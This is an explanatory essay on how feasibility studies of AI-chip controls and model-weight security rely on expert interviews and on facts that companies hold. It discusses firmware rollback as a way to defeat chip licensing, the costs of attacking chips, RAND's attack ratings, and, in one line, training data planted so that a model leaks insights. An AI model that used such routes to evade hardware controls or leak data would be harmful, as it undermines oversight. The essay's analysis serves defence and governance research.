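# Expert interviews and industry-held knowledge in feasibility studies of AI hardware and security

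## Which facts do these studies need that only companies hold?

A feasibility study of AI hardware or security is a research report on whether a proposed safeguard could work in practice. The safeguard might track AI chips after their sale, stop a chip whose licence has run out, let an inspector verify what a data centre computes, or keep thieves from copying a trained AI model. Researchers try to establish whether engineers could build it, how long that would take, what it would cost and which attackers it would withstand. Many of these studies respond to the American export controls of October 2022, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the controls, also asked for proposals for technical mechanisms to support them.

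Companies hold much of the evidence these studies need and publish little of it. Researchers read patents, product manuals and white papers, then ask people who know the systems about what the documents leave out. Studies that rely on documents alone can misjudge how ready a mechanism is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. Such a rating would be too low if a chip company had a working prototype it hadn't disclosed, or too high if the mechanism had an undisclosed flaw.

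### The hardware in brief

An AI chip is a processor that does the multiplications needed to train and run AI models, a great many at a time. Nvidia is the leading designer, and studies usually call it the manufacturer, although TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the chips. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, which has about 80 billion transistors and belongs to the Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell.

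Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that controls its hardware. Nvidia writes the H100's firmware and signs it with a private key, producing a signature that the chip can check. At start-up, a check called secure boot lets the chip run only firmware signed by an approved party. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100 from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes secure boot as a chain in which one small processor on the chip verifies the next one's firmware before that processor may start.

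Attestation is a chip's cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique key in its fuses, tiny links that cannot be restored once burned. On request, the chip returns a signed report of 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware. The verifier compares these fingerprints with reference values from an Nvidia server and uses another Nvidia service to check whether the chip's certificates are still valid. An outsider who checks a chip this way still relies on Nvidia for the key and the reference values.

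Confidential computing keeps data and code hidden from the machine's operator while the machine processes them. A hospital can use it to rent a chip in a data centre without letting the data centre's owner read patient records. Nvidia's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that confidential computing on the company's chips works only alongside a similar protection in the main processor, from Intel or AMD.

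### Who holds what

| Holder | Facts a study may need | What outsiders can read | Why the rest stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Circuit design, firmware source code, custody of signing keys, spare secure memory, results of internal attack tests | White papers, patents, product briefs, some driver code | Trade secrets, fear of helping attackers, liability for admitted flaws |
| Cloud operator | Number and place of chips, what customers run, fault and repair rates, layout of buildings | Price lists, regions, chip types for rent | Contracts with customers, competition, physical security |
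| AI company | Who can copy the model weights, how internal networks are separated, past intrusions, true training compute | Policies, general security commitments, self-reported compute figures | Fear of helping thieves, trade secrets, liability |

Gu and colleagues show how much of the first row a skilled outsider can find out. Nvidia has opened the source code of some drivers, but most of the parts that matter for confidential computing are closed. Several security processors appear in its white papers only as boxes in a diagram. Its patents give more detail, but in legal language broad enough to cover many possible designs. The researchers had to rely on an Nvidia engineer's answer on a developer forum for the order in which the H100's processors start. Nvidia staff said in a conference talk that one processor handles attestation, while the company's patents describe a different one doing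 so, and the researchers could not resolve the discrepancy from outside the company.

Gu and colleagues also scanned the H100's control registers, the addresses through which software on the host machine reads and sets the chip's state. With confidential computing on, 1,042 of them still returned values. Nvidia has not documented publicly what each register does, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the exposure is harmless. The researchers also marked one of the six routes by which data travels between processor and chip as unknown, because the software that runs it is closed. Feasibility studies commonly leave gaps like these where public information runs out.

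According to Ansari, cloud operators already record which chips a customer uses and for how many hours, how the chips are networked, and how much power and bandwidth they use, because billing, service optimisation and fraud detection depend on it. Each operator sees only its own machines, and nobody combines the records. Companies also know about hardware faults that are rarely published. Nvidia acknowledged one case in an advisory to customers. On certain Hopper chips, a repair permanently switches off a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, which changes the measurements that attestation relies on. With some driver versions, a sound chip can then fail the check. Anyone who proposes to cut off chips that fail attestation needs to know how often this happens in a fleet of 100,000, and operators and Nvidia hold the repair records needed to find out.

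From AI companies, these studies need facts about defences against theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A company may publish a commitment to limit access to the weights, but it does not disclose how many employees can actually copy them or what its last intrusion test found. Companies also self-report how much computation went into a model. Ansari reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking that figure in any of them.

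Some reasons for silence are better than others. Contracts bind an operator even when it would like to talk, and a customer can use a written admission of a weakness in a lawsuit. Security is the easiest reason for companies to defend in public. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that publishing a mechanism in full could expose chip designers' intellectual property and show attackers how to get around it. They propose making only the mechanism open, not the rest of the chip. Rohlf (2024), a critic of chip-based controls, expects a state to extract the firmware from chips it has bought, take it apart, and go after the source code where engineers write it. If he is right, secrecy hampers independent researchers more than it hampers the attackers of most concern in feasibility studies.

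### A chip that stops without a licence

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report that shaped much later work. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report proposes, among other things, an operating licence. A security module on each data-centre chip would block the chip from working unless the owner regularly obtained a new licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. A smuggled chip would get no new key and would stop working. The operating licence is an example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in or next to a chip that reports on or limits how the chip is used.

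CNAS judged the idea feasible. It argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features, and that "moderate development effort" would probably close the gaps. Protecting against an owner with tools and physical access would be harder, since commercial security features seldom have to withstand such attacks. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this protection. It also suggested an early version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update.

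Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out such an update in detail. In his design, a licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). His example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence and checks that it names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid. The chip then records the serial number, adds the cycles to an allowance and counts down as it works. At zero it halts and looks for the next licence.

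Whether this works depends on a handful of facts about the chip:

- Can the owner reinstall old firmware? Versions from before the update carry a valid Nvidia signature but no licence check. Rollback protection, a counter of the lowest permitted version that can only go up, would keep them out.
- Is there memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and how much of it is free? The chip needs it to remember which licences it has used.
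- Can the owner reset the clock? A licence that expires on a date needs a clock that nobody can turn back. Petrie counts cycles instead, so the question becomes whether someone can tamper with the counter.
- Where are the keys? The regulator's public key sits inside the firmware, so anyone who obtained Nvidia's signing key could replace it. How Nvidia guards that key is for Nvidia to know.

One such fact is whether the H100 has rollback protection. If it does, Petrie estimates that firmware licensing could reach both new chips and chips already sold within about a year. If it doesn't, an owner could remove the licence requirement by loading older firmware, and licensing would have to wait for new hardware, which Petrie estimates would take two to four years. His evidence for the protection is Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which lists "rollback protection" among the functions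 of a security component. He infers that the chip must also contain secure memory, because the firmware version counter has to be stored somewhere.

The inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much of that memory is free. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused. Suppose that each licence uses up one bit and that a chip serves for four years. With 50 free bits, each licence has to last about a month, and with ten, nearly five months. A smuggler who diverts a chip just after renewal can use it for that long, so the strength of the control depends on an unpublished number. If there is no usable memory at all, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data at each start, which the regulator then signs. This prevents the reuse of old licences but makes the system more complicated. He roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six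 for a sturdier version, and says that the details needed to firm up these estimates are not public.

The answer to the question about keys also affects how much an attack costs. Rohlf argues that a single flaw in firmware shared by every chip, once found, works on all of them, so attacking the ten-thousandth chip costs almost nothing. If an attacker instead has to extract a separate key from each chip with laboratory equipment, at say $5,000 per chip, attacking 10,000 chips costs $50 million. Outsiders would need the firmware and the circuit design to know which case applies. In a later design, Petrie (2025) moved the licence check from firmware to thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. This design no longer depends on whether old firmware will load, but it requires a new chip, and only a chip designer can say how it would affect performance and production.

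Nvidia has since published only a partial answer to the rollback question. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that secure boot on both Hopper and Blackwell admits only firmware with Nvidia's signature, but old firmware has a valid signature too. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* is more specific. It describes a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported" on Hopper systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later. This could mean that the chip blocks the older version, or merely that Nvidia will not help a customer who installs it, and the two readings lead to opposite findings for a licence scheme. The note applies to Hopper systems, and extending it to Blackwell would be an assumption. Nvidia also has no obvious motive to clarify the point, as it publicly opposes building kill switches into chips.

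Other answers have changed from one chip generation to the next. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its main memory unencrypted, while the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts it. No cloud operator offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time, so the researchers could not measure the overhead of the added protection. Published facts also reach researchers slowly. In April 2026 Ansari, relying on an earlier paper, reported that Nvidia's confidential computing could not span several chips, although Nvidia's white paper of August 2025 had already listed multi-chip modes for both generations.

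### Withheld facts and unknown ones

Economists call this information asymmetry, where one party, here the manufacturer or operator, knows facts that the other needs and cannot check. For example, somebody at Nvidia can look up the number of free bits in the H100's secure memory.

Other gaps remain because nobody has the answer yet, including the companies. Nobody knows how long a well-funded state laboratory would need to defeat a tamper-proof casing that has not been built. CNAS's range of 18 months to four years is a forecast, and the same range from an Nvidia engineer would also be a forecast, though a better informed one. For some questions, companies hold only part of what is needed. Ansari notes that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions, but that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise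 their work. Cloud operators hold data that would help with such a test, but they do not know what it would show.

When a company withholds a fact, someone with access to it can report it, though they may not be free to speak or may not tell the truth. When nobody knows the fact, even a candid insider can only offer a judgement, which may be no better than an outside specialist's. If a study attributes both kinds of claim to "experts" without distinguishing them, readers can't tell which of these doubts applies. Experiments can sometimes reveal withheld facts too, as with the H100's registers, though few independent laboratories do such work.

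Expert elicitation is the general name for collecting the judgement of knowledgeable people on a question that published data do not settle. It takes several forms:

- An interview is a conversation with one person or a few, usually semi-structured, which means that it follows a prepared list of questions but may depart from it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have relied on interviews.
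- A workshop brings participants together, so that they hear and can challenge one another's answers.
- A survey puts the same questions to many people separately.
- Structured elicitation follows fixed rules and asks for numbers, which the researchers score or combine by a stated method.

O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop where policy researchers met specialists in machine learning and hardware security. The workshop produced a list of open questions, including how well existing secure boot could protect a licensing scheme. Chip companies already have part of the answer, but none of the report's ten authors lists a chip company as an affiliation.

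## Who is interviewed, and how are they chosen?

No public directory lists the people who know how an AI chip starts up or who at an AI company can copy a model, so researchers have to find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check one another's compliance with rules on large AI systems, describes this search more fully than most studies. Its five authors, three of whom work at RAND, held 18 semi-structured interviews. They sought specialists in computer security, computing hardware, machine learning and AI policy among their own professional contacts, people whose papers they had read, and people recommended by the first interviewees.

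In purposive sampling, researchers choose people for what they know instead of drawing names at random. Unlike a random sample, a purposive sample can't be used to estimate what share of specialists hold a view, whatever its size, so a view held by most interviewees may not be held by most specialists. This limitation matters little when the question is about a fact internal to one company. A hundred randomly chosen computer scientists could only guess how much spare secure memory the H100 has, while one engineer who worked on that part of the chip could answer.

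In snowball sampling, researchers ask their first interviewees whom to speak to next. Baker and colleagues ended their script for generalists with this question, and the script also included a question about what else they should read. The method suits a small field, where a member of one research group can name the others. One academic told them that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good research on attacking hardware, and that these groups know each other. The same academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. But people tend to recommend colleagues whose work they respect, and those colleagues have often read the same papers and drawn the same conclusions. Baker and colleagues also found candidates for interview among the people whose papers they had read, and interviewees suggested more papers.

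Other studies explain less about their choices. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts in six categories, but its methodology chapter does not explain how RAND found the people in each. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 for *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They give two criteria for choosing the security regimes they compare, such as those for nuclear plants and hospitals, but their account of the interviews gives none for choosing interviewees. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal for checking roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers at known places, names seven professors as interviewees without explaining why they were chosen.

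| Study | Number | Backgrounds | Named? | Selection rule | Current staff of the companies concerned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 18 interviews | Computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy, international relations | No | Own networks, authors of papers, recommendations | Not stated; some industry experience |
| RAND | 32 experts | 14 staff of frontier AI companies, 6 security experts from industry, 6 national security officials, 4 independent experts who had worked at AI organisations, 2 specialists in insider threats | 18 contributors named, others not | Categories only | Yes, 14 from AI companies |
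| Mitch and colleagues | 17 interviews | Federal government, AI industry, cybersecurity | No | None given with the account of the interviews | AI industry included, number not stated |
| *Location Verification for AI Chips* | 7 professors | University research | Yes, all | None given | No |
| O'Gara and colleagues | One workshop; ten authors | Hardware security, machine learning, policy | The authors sign the paper | Three research fields | None among the authors |

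RAND's panel is the only one here with a stated number of insiders. Of its 32 experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and eight of those 14 were senior security staff. The chip studies identify no such group. Baker and colleagues say their interviewees had industry experience, but they don't name the companies or say whether anyone still worked there, so readers can't tell whether any interviewee had current access to Nvidia's firmware.

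### When interviewing can stop

Qualitative researchers usually aim for saturation, the point at which further interviews produce nothing new. A team studying a licensing scheme could list every distinct objection and note the interview in which it first came up. If the first five interviews produce 20 objections, the next five add four, and three more add none, the team has some reason to stop.

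Interviews can still miss a flaw that some specialists know about. Suppose one specialist in ten knows of a certain flaw and would mention it. If researchers interviewed 18 specialists chosen at random, the chance that none of them would mention it is 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 15 per cent. With seven interviewees, the chance is 48 per cent. If only one specialist in twenty would mention the flaw, 18 interviews would miss it 40 per cent of the time. Researchers can improve these odds by choosing their interviewees well. The odds get worse if all the interviewees come from one circle, because people who don't know of a flaw tend to work with others who don't know of it either.

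Baker and colleagues give no stopping rule in their appendix on the interviews. They may have stopped at 18 because new interviews no longer produced new answers, or because they had no time for more. They also adapted their questions to each person. Generalists commented on the whole framework, while specialists got questions such as how precisely physical measurements could reveal how heavily a chip is being used. The 18 interviews may have produced only one or two answers to a narrow question like that, even if they reached saturation on the broad ones.

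Saturation can also come too early when no interviewee has access to the fact in question. Ten outside specialists who read the product brief that Petrie used would probably also infer that the H100 has rollback protection, and an eleventh interview would add nothing. The researchers would reach saturation without learning whether the protection works.

### Who is missing

The best-informed people are often the hardest to interview. Baker and colleagues' sample questions include how likely it is that confidential computing on the H100 "is securely implemented". Nvidia's engineers are best placed to answer, but non-disclosure agreements (contracts that forbid sharing confidential information) usually prevent them from discussing source code or internal tests. They may explain how secure boot works in general, but an academic could do that too. If Nvidia approves an interview, it may also choose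 the interviewee and limit the topics, in which case the researcher gets something close to a company statement.

Former employees may feel freer to talk, although such agreements often continue after the job ends. Their knowledge also goes out of date. An engineer who left Nvidia when the H100 was new might not know that the later B100 encrypts its main memory. A study that interviews former employees should therefore give the year each one left and the product they worked on. Four of RAND's experts were independent specialists who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations, but the methodology chapter does not give the dates.

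Interviewees may also have a financial interest in the answer. Chip and AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which people may keep after they leave. A holder of Nvidia shares might play down a mechanism that could put off foreign buyers. But Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how exported chips are used, they could relax bans on whole countries, and American companies could earn more. A shareholder who agrees would have a reason to exaggerate how well verification works. Readers therefore can't tell from share ownership alone which way to correct an answer, but researchers who know about the shares have a reason to look for a source without the same stake.

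People outside the companies have interests as well. Baker and colleagues asked which research projects would most advance the field, and an academic might recommend a project they hope to get funded. RAND's interviewees at AI companies commented on security measures that their employers might have to pay for. This makes them useful witnesses on what a measure would disrupt but less reliable on whether it is worth the cost. RAND has conflict-of-interest rules for its own research, including staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure, but its methodology chapter does not report whether any of the 32 experts held shares in the companies under discussion or consulted for them.

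Snowball sampling also tends to miss experts outside the researchers' own circle. A study of chip tracking might need a technician who replaces faulty chips, a customs investigator, an engineer at TSMC, or someone who has broken into similar hardware for a living. An academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious hardware security researchers and mentioned significant groups in East Asia. Baker and colleagues describe their interviewees' professional backgrounds but not their countries. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the interviewees all work at universities, although the scheme depends on chip designers adding secure checks to firmware. Specialists who think a proposal is hopeless may also turn down an interview. Neither RAND's methodology chapter nor Baker and colleagues' appendix gives the number of refusals, so readers cannot judge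 how much this affected either panel.

### How many independent opinions?

The number of experts interviewed overstates the evidence if they got their information from the same source. For example, if five academics tell an interviewer the order in which the H100's processors start, but all five learned it from the forum answer that Gu and colleagues relied on, the study still has only one source for that claim.

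In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, four of the seven interviewees (Ari Juels, AbdelRahman Abdou, Katharina Kohls and Zachary Weinberg) also wrote or co-wrote works among the paper's ten references. Their interviews may explain those works or correct a misreading of them, but do not independently confirm them.

Studies can share sources with one another too. Mitch and colleagues used the security levels from RAND's 2024 study as a reference point in their interviews, and Henry Alexander Bradley co-wrote both reports. Gabriel Kulp co-wrote the paper by Baker and colleagues and the workshop paper by O'Gara and colleagues, and RAND thanks him for help with its study of model weights. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes agreement between these reports weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

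Interview technique adds to the problem. Baker and colleagues allowed for showing interviewees draft figures, which makes errors easier to spot but also steers everyone towards the same categories. RAND showed its experts tentative scores for how feasible different attacks were, asked for corrections, and later brought experts together in workshops. Such discussion can remove mistakes, but it also makes the experts' final opinions less independent than their initial ones.

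A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that each of n experts estimates the same quantity, such as the months needed to design a licensing chip. Each estimate differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. Any two experts' errors have a correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all n estimates then has an error variance of

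σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m fully independent experts, the variance would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With an illustrative correlation of r = 0.3 between their errors, 18 experts are equivalent to 18 / 6.1, or about three, independent experts. A panel of seven would be equivalent to 2.5 and a panel of 32 to about 3.1. No panel, however large, would exceed 1 / r, here about 3.3, because averaging removes each person's private errors but not the shared ones.

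The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- All the experts answer the same question with a number.
- Each is equally reliable, and the researchers give each answer the same weight.
- Every pair of experts has the same correlation.
- The errors have an average of zero, so the experts as a group have no fixed lean towards optimism or pessimism.

Interviews for feasibility studies meet few of these conditions. In RAND's study, for example, most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attack methods, so a typical score comes from fewer than 32 people. None of the studies measured r, and 0.3 is an assumption. At a correlation of 0.1, the 18 experts would be equivalent to nearly seven independent experts, and at 0.5 to about two. The formula therefore can't give an exact discount for a particular panel, but it shows that even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of interviewing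 many people.

Suppose that the 18 people came from two unconnected circles of nine, with a correlation of 0.3 within each circle and none between them. They would be equivalent to 5.3 independent experts instead of three. A researcher who has already spoken to nine academics from one network would therefore learn more from a few repair technicians or former chip engineers than from nine more academics in the same network.

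Interviewees' independence matters less when researchers are looking for mistakes. Baker and colleagues used their interviews mainly to check their findings, asking experts to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrower technical questions. Any one of the 18 interviewees can refute a claim the other 17 accepted by showing that an attack works. But if nobody objects, how strongly that supports the findings again depends on whether the interviewees had different knowledge or the same blind spots.

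RAND's list of attacks includes some methods without public evidence, because multiple experts testified that someone had used them in the real world. Testimony from two officials would be good support for such an entry if each had investigated a different intrusion, but it would amount to one source if both had read the same classified report. A reader of RAND's study cannot tell which was the case.

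### Named or anonymous

Baker and colleagues kept their interviewees' identities confidential under policies for human-subjects research. Anonymity makes it easier to speak frankly. An engineer who thinks a product's attestation is weak may tell a researcher so if the employer cannot trace the remark. Government officials who have seen secret intrusions have similar reasons to stay unnamed. Without the option of anonymity, researchers would hear mostly from professors, retired people and company spokespeople.

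Readers cannot look up what an unnamed expert has worked on or who employs that person, and they cannot tell whether one person took part in several studies. Baker and colleagues, RAND, and Mitch and colleagues report 67 interviews or interviewees between them. Because the field is small, the number of different people could be noticeably lower, but nobody outside the research teams can count them without names.

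Even when a document names every expert consulted, readers may not be able to tell which claims those experts support. *Location Verification for AI Chips* names the professors who gave advice and lists their universities, so readers can check their expertise, and any of them could object publicly if the proposal misused their advice. But the document attributes no particular statement to any of them, and it warns readers not to take it as a statement of their views.

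RAND let its experts choose whether to be named. It thanks 18 by name and others anonymously, and warns that not all of them support every conclusion. It does not say which of the six categories of interviewee each named person belongs to, or which claims each one informed.

Reports can name people who speak on the record. The National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024) summarises a workshop for government and private stakeholders and attributes remarks to named speakers, including some on verification work at the chip designer Qualcomm. Readers can tell who is speaking and for whom, but a speaker who represents a company in public is unlikely to volunteer its unpublished weaknesses.

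Specialists can also become co-authors, as the hardware security academics did in O'Gara and colleagues' paper. Co-authors take public responsibility for the technical claims and can correct a draft before publication. But they have a stake in the paper's success, so a study that relies on its own authors for expertise still needs outside reviewers.

Baker and colleagues sometimes cite individual conversations by number and year, such as "Interview #2, 2024", and describe that interviewee as an academic in hardware security. Readers can then see when two claims come from the same person and roughly what that person knows. Researchers could extend this to a short entry for every interviewee, such as "former firmware engineer at a chip designer, left in 2023, worked on secure boot, holds shares, recommended by interviewee 4". This entry leaves out the name but shows a possible conflict of interest,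 how old the person's knowledge is, and which other interviewee recommended them. Peer reviewers could see the names in confidence and check that the descriptions are accurate.

How much detail a report gives about an interviewee has to depend on how many people fit the description. If only five engineers worked on a chip's secure boot and one left in 2023, colleagues would recognise that person from a description that included those facts. "Former chip company engineer, left within the past five years" would protect the person better, but readers wouldn't know whether their knowledge covers the H100 or only its predecessor. Researchers can agree the wording with each interviewee before the interview, so that the interviewee knows how much it will reveal.

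## What do security practitioners and cloud operators add?

Security practitioners defend computer networks or break into them for a living, and some have seen attacks that no public record describes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on this knowledge to examine how AI companies could keep thieves from copying a trained model. It lists 38 methods of attack, defines five classes of attacker and rates how likely each class is to succeed with each method. It uses these ratings to derive five levels of security that a company could aim for.

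The methods range from tricking an employee into giving up a password to an armed break-in. RAND took candidates mainly from published work and from its 32 experts, then looked for evidence that someone had used each one successfully against a real digital system. A method could get onto the final list in one of three ways:

- RAND found evidence of a real attack.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, as with several methods aimed specifically at AI systems.
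- Several experts testified to real attacks without public evidence, which admitted a few advanced methods that states use.

According to RAND, attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods. For the few with no direct evidence of use, it cites similar cases.

### What a rating means

RAND classifies attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The last three columns of this table give its ratings for three of the 38 methods.

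| Attacker class | People and time | Budget up to | Single zero-days | Zero-days at scale | Side channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider with fewer resources but better access | $1 million | 4 | 2 | 1 |
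| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An attacker can find or buy one for a particular operation, or have a steady supply of them ("at scale"). A side-channel attack recovers secrets from physical traces of computing, such as a machine's radio emissions.

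Each of RAND's ratings from 1 to 5 stands for a range of probabilities that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. A 1 means up to 20 per cent, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80 per cent. For methods of getting round a particular defence, such as a tamper-proof casing, RAND assumes that the target has that defence.

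An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needs other methods to steal them, so the rating isn't the chance of stealing a model. A theft that needs three independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, would succeed about half the time. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's chances. A method with a 20 per cent chance per operation would have a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run class 4 operations more than 100 times a year.

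RAND asked the experts rating each method to consider whether the target would have the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. A low rating for an armed break-in may therefore reflect a state's reluctance to use force as much as the target's physical security. In the table, 20 of the 38 methods have the top rating for class 5.

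### From evidence to a security requirement

The row for single zero-days, rated 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, shows how RAND combined different kinds of evidence. RAND documented a market for zero-days, with prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million depending on the platform. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, repeats these figures. People evidently buy and use zero-days, so RAND didn't need confidential testimony to include the method in its list.

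The prices fit the order of the ratings. The cheapest zero-day would cost a class 2 attacker's whole budget. A crime syndicate with $1 million could buy many cheap ones but not the most expensive, while a class 4 operation could afford four of the most expensive. But prices can't show that a syndicate's chance of success is between 60 and 80 per cent, because that also depends on whether the target uses the affected software and whether the flaw gets an attacker close to the weights.

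The experts gave the numbers over several rounds of estimates and corrections. Some answered in words or with a range, so RAND could not simply calculate an average. It describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, which means that its researchers had to judge where the centre lay. For single zero-days, documents support the claim that the method is real, but the probabilities come from the experts' estimates and the researchers' judgment.

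Each of the five security levels corresponds to one class of attacker. A company at level 3, for example, should be able to stop most crime syndicates and insiders. RAND describes the highest level more cautiously, saying it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most class 5 operations. As a basic rule, RAND places the defence against a method in the lowest level whose attackers are rated above 1 for that method. Defences against single zero-days therefore start at level 2, against zero-days at scale at level 3, and against side channels at level 4.

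Under this rule, the step from 1 to 2 matters most, while a change from 4 to 5 would not affect the level. If the experts had put a syndicate's chance of succeeding with side channels at 25 per cent instead of, say, 15, the defences would have moved down to level 3, and a company that wanted protection only from criminals and its own staff would have needed them too. RAND adjusted the levels in further rounds with experts rather than applying the rule mechanically, to account for how defences work together and to provide a second barrier where one might fail.

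In its text, RAND counts eight methods that are infeasible for classes 1 to 3 but feasible for class 4 or 5. Its table lists nine, so it is worth counting the rows before using this number.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stolen passwords. They differed widely on physical intrusion, supply chains, spying through people, and unusual ways into data and networks. Their estimates were closer for the three weaker classes of attacker than for the two strongest. Their answers varied especially on side channels and zero-days at scale.

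RAND's table gives one number per cell, without a range. A 2 could mean that every expert said 2, or that half said 1 and half said 3. The difference matters for side channels, because class 4's rating of 2 is only one point above the threshold for requiring a defence. For attacks specific to AI, most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the answer. RAND treats this shared uncertainty as a finding and calls for more research, but the table shows a score for these attacks without marking it as uncertain.

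RAND disregarded scores that contradicted existing evidence. It gives the example of an expert who calls a method infeasible for a class of attacker when several attackers in that class have used it. This rule is reasonable, but it removes low scores more easily than high ones, because a lack of known attacks doesn't prove that a method is infeasible. It may therefore push the ratings up somewhat.

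Professional interests could push in the same direction. Dan Lahav, a co-author of *Securing AI Model Weights*, is chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, according to the company's page on the report. Such companies gain business when AI developers take threats seriously. But RAND lists his outside affiliation, and the AI company staff on the panel had a financial reason to lean the other way.

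### What the 2026 study changed

RAND's ratings describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND marked seven methods as liable to change very rapidly, namely social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack), password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. The attacker classes may also become outdated. RAND defines them by number of specialists, time and money, so a cheap tool that did a skilled hacker's work would let an attacker with a small budget match one from a higher class. By the 2026 study, RAND researchers' workshop notes included a category for attacks by autonomous AI agents.

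Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker from the 2024 ratings for model weights and applied the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They did not update the ratings for weights. A company can keep its weights on guarded servers, but insights are also in documents, on laptops and in people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

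The researchers reviewed the literature and consulted experts through worksheets, a workshop and interviews. Participants rated attacks and defences on the worksheets two weeks before the two-day workshop, held in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten of the 20 participants attended the workshop, and the other ten contributed in writing. The researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. They then sorted their notes and transcripts by theme, using a fixed set of codes, and asked the participants, as well as attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, to comment on a draft.

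To check whether each security level was strong enough, the researchers calculated "gap scores", which compare experts' ratings of what an attacker can do with their ratings of how well the defences work. If experts rate an attack at 4 for class 3 but rate the defences at level 3 at only 2, the gap suggests that level 3 needs stronger measures. A gap in the other direction suggests that level 3 is stricter than necessary. The 2024 study had no comparable numerical check on its levels. Both ratings are still expert opinions, though, so a gap score can show that the experts' views are inconsistent but not which of them is wrong.

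The report describes the rating scale in two ways. In the methods chapter, experts answer yes or no and the researchers convert the combined answers to a five-point scale. In the attacks chapter, experts rate feasibility directly from 1 to 5. If ten experts each think an attack has a 55 per cent chance of success, all ten might answer yes, and the combined score could be a 5. On the 2024 scale, a 55 per cent chance is a 3. Scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because yes-or-no answers measure how many experts consider an attack feasible, not how likely it is to succeed.

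The study lists 44 attack methods and marks six as new:

- questioning employees indirectly to draw out what they know
- learning insights from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- planting training data that makes a model collect or leak insights.

These six attacks came from consultation with experts, who asked for defences with no equivalent in the 2024 study. The researchers then described the attacks that those defences would stop. A search of published incidents could easily miss such attacks, because an engineer revealing too much at a conference doesn't lead to an incident report. Workshop participants confirmed that a major insight could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

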